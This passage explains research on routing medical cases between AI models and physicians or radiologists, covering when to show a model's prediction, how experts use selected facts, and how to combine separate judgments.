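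A system can also show an expert selected facts from the record instead of a prediction. Guo and Spiess study how to choose them when the person has time for only a few. The designer usually doesn't know what the person has already found out. For a sophisticated user, meaning someone who also draws correct conclusions from the system's choice of facts, they prove that the safe approach is to assume no private information at all. Let R(σ, U) be the user's expected squared error under the selection rule σ when they have side information U. Then

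R(σ, U) ≤ R(σ, none).

Extra information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly, so having none is the worst case. The rule that works best without extra information therefore has the lowest worst-case error.

A safe choice is not always the best one. Suppose two independent facts account for 4 and 3 units of squared error, and the system can show only one of them.

| Fact shown | Error left if the physician knows neither | Error left if the physician already knows the larger fact |
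|---|---|---|
| The larger (4) | 3 | 3 |
| The smaller (3) | 4 | 0 |

Showing the larger fact guarantees an error of at most 3, which is the best guarantee available. But if physicians nearly always discover that fact during the examination, showing it would repeat what they already know, and showing the smaller fact would be much more useful.

The result does not extend to a naive user, who takes the displayed facts at face value and infers nothing from what the system left out. An example adapted from Guo and Spiess shows that private information can make such a user worse off. A patient is equally likely to have the first of two warning signs, the second, or neither, and the system highlights a sign only if it is present. When nothing is highlighted, a sophisticated user concludes that both signs are absent. A naive user still gives each sign a one-third chance, for a total squared error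 of 0.22. If that user has privately checked that one sign is absent, they raise the chance of the other to one half, and the error grows to 0.25. The private fact is correct and the user reasons correctly from it, but they overlook that the lack of a highlight rules out the other sign too.

The theorem also measures how well a person can reconstruct the recorded facts, which is not always the same as making a good decision about the patient. Radiologists who overlook the overlap between their own reading and a model's may not use selected facts in a sophisticated way either.

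### When to hand over the case without showing the prediction

A clean handover is ordinary deferral to an expert who hasn't seen the model's prediction. It loses whatever the model could have added but prevents double counting. Agarwal and colleagues compared it with letting the model decide alone and with showing the model's prediction to the radiologist. Their policy chose among the three using only the model's prediction, so a router could use it without seeing any side information.

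Assigning a case to either a radiologist or the model alone usually worked better than showing the radiologist the model's prediction. For airspace opacity, a broad class of cloudy areas in the lungs, the policy that minimized decision errors sent about half of the cases to radiologists, most of them without the prediction. When the model was confident that a finding was absent, its prediction helped radiologists, but the model alone did better. When the model was uncertain, radiologists alone did better than the model, and seeing its prediction made their decisions worse. Compared with having a radiologist read every case at $10 each, the policy saved $4.90 per case and reduced decision errors.

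The result depends on how these radiologists combined information. If they had combined it perfectly, the policy would have given many more cases to radiologists who could see the prediction. Even then, with a missed finding costing $10,000, the model would have decided 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would have agreed with it anyway. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses data from the same experiment to choose among the same three options, but it leaves out every reading with a clinical history, so it can't show how private information would change the best policy.

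Handing a decision to one party works less well than combining both judgments when neither party has enough evidence alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects 1 patient in 1,000. The physician and the AI each detect 70% of cases, wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients, and rely on separate evidence. After one positive flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. After two, it is 83.1%, which a router that picks only one party could never reach.

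In simulations in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022), combining the judgments of a person and a model mattered less when the two shared few features, and the paper suggests that sending each case to one of them may be prudent. However, its combined judgment is a weighted average, which can't add separate pieces of evidence. If Y = X + U, and the model predicts X while the person predicts U, a simple average gives half of Y. The paper's conclusion is sensible for a system that can only average, but a physician who sees both pieces of evidence may be able to add them.

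A hospital deciding which model predictions to show its experts needs to know how much of the model's evidence they already have. A score based on laboratory trends is a good candidate if the physician has no time to review those trends. A prediction from an X-ray that the radiologist is about to read is a poor one, unless the radiologist can learn to account for the shared evidence. If an algorithm can combine the two answers, the expert can answer without seeing the model's prediction, and the system can still use both.

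The choice also affects the router's training data, because experts' answers without the prediction can't replace their answers with it. A hospital can collect both by recording each expert's answer before and after showing the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues did this with 35 of their radiologists and found no evidence that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality.
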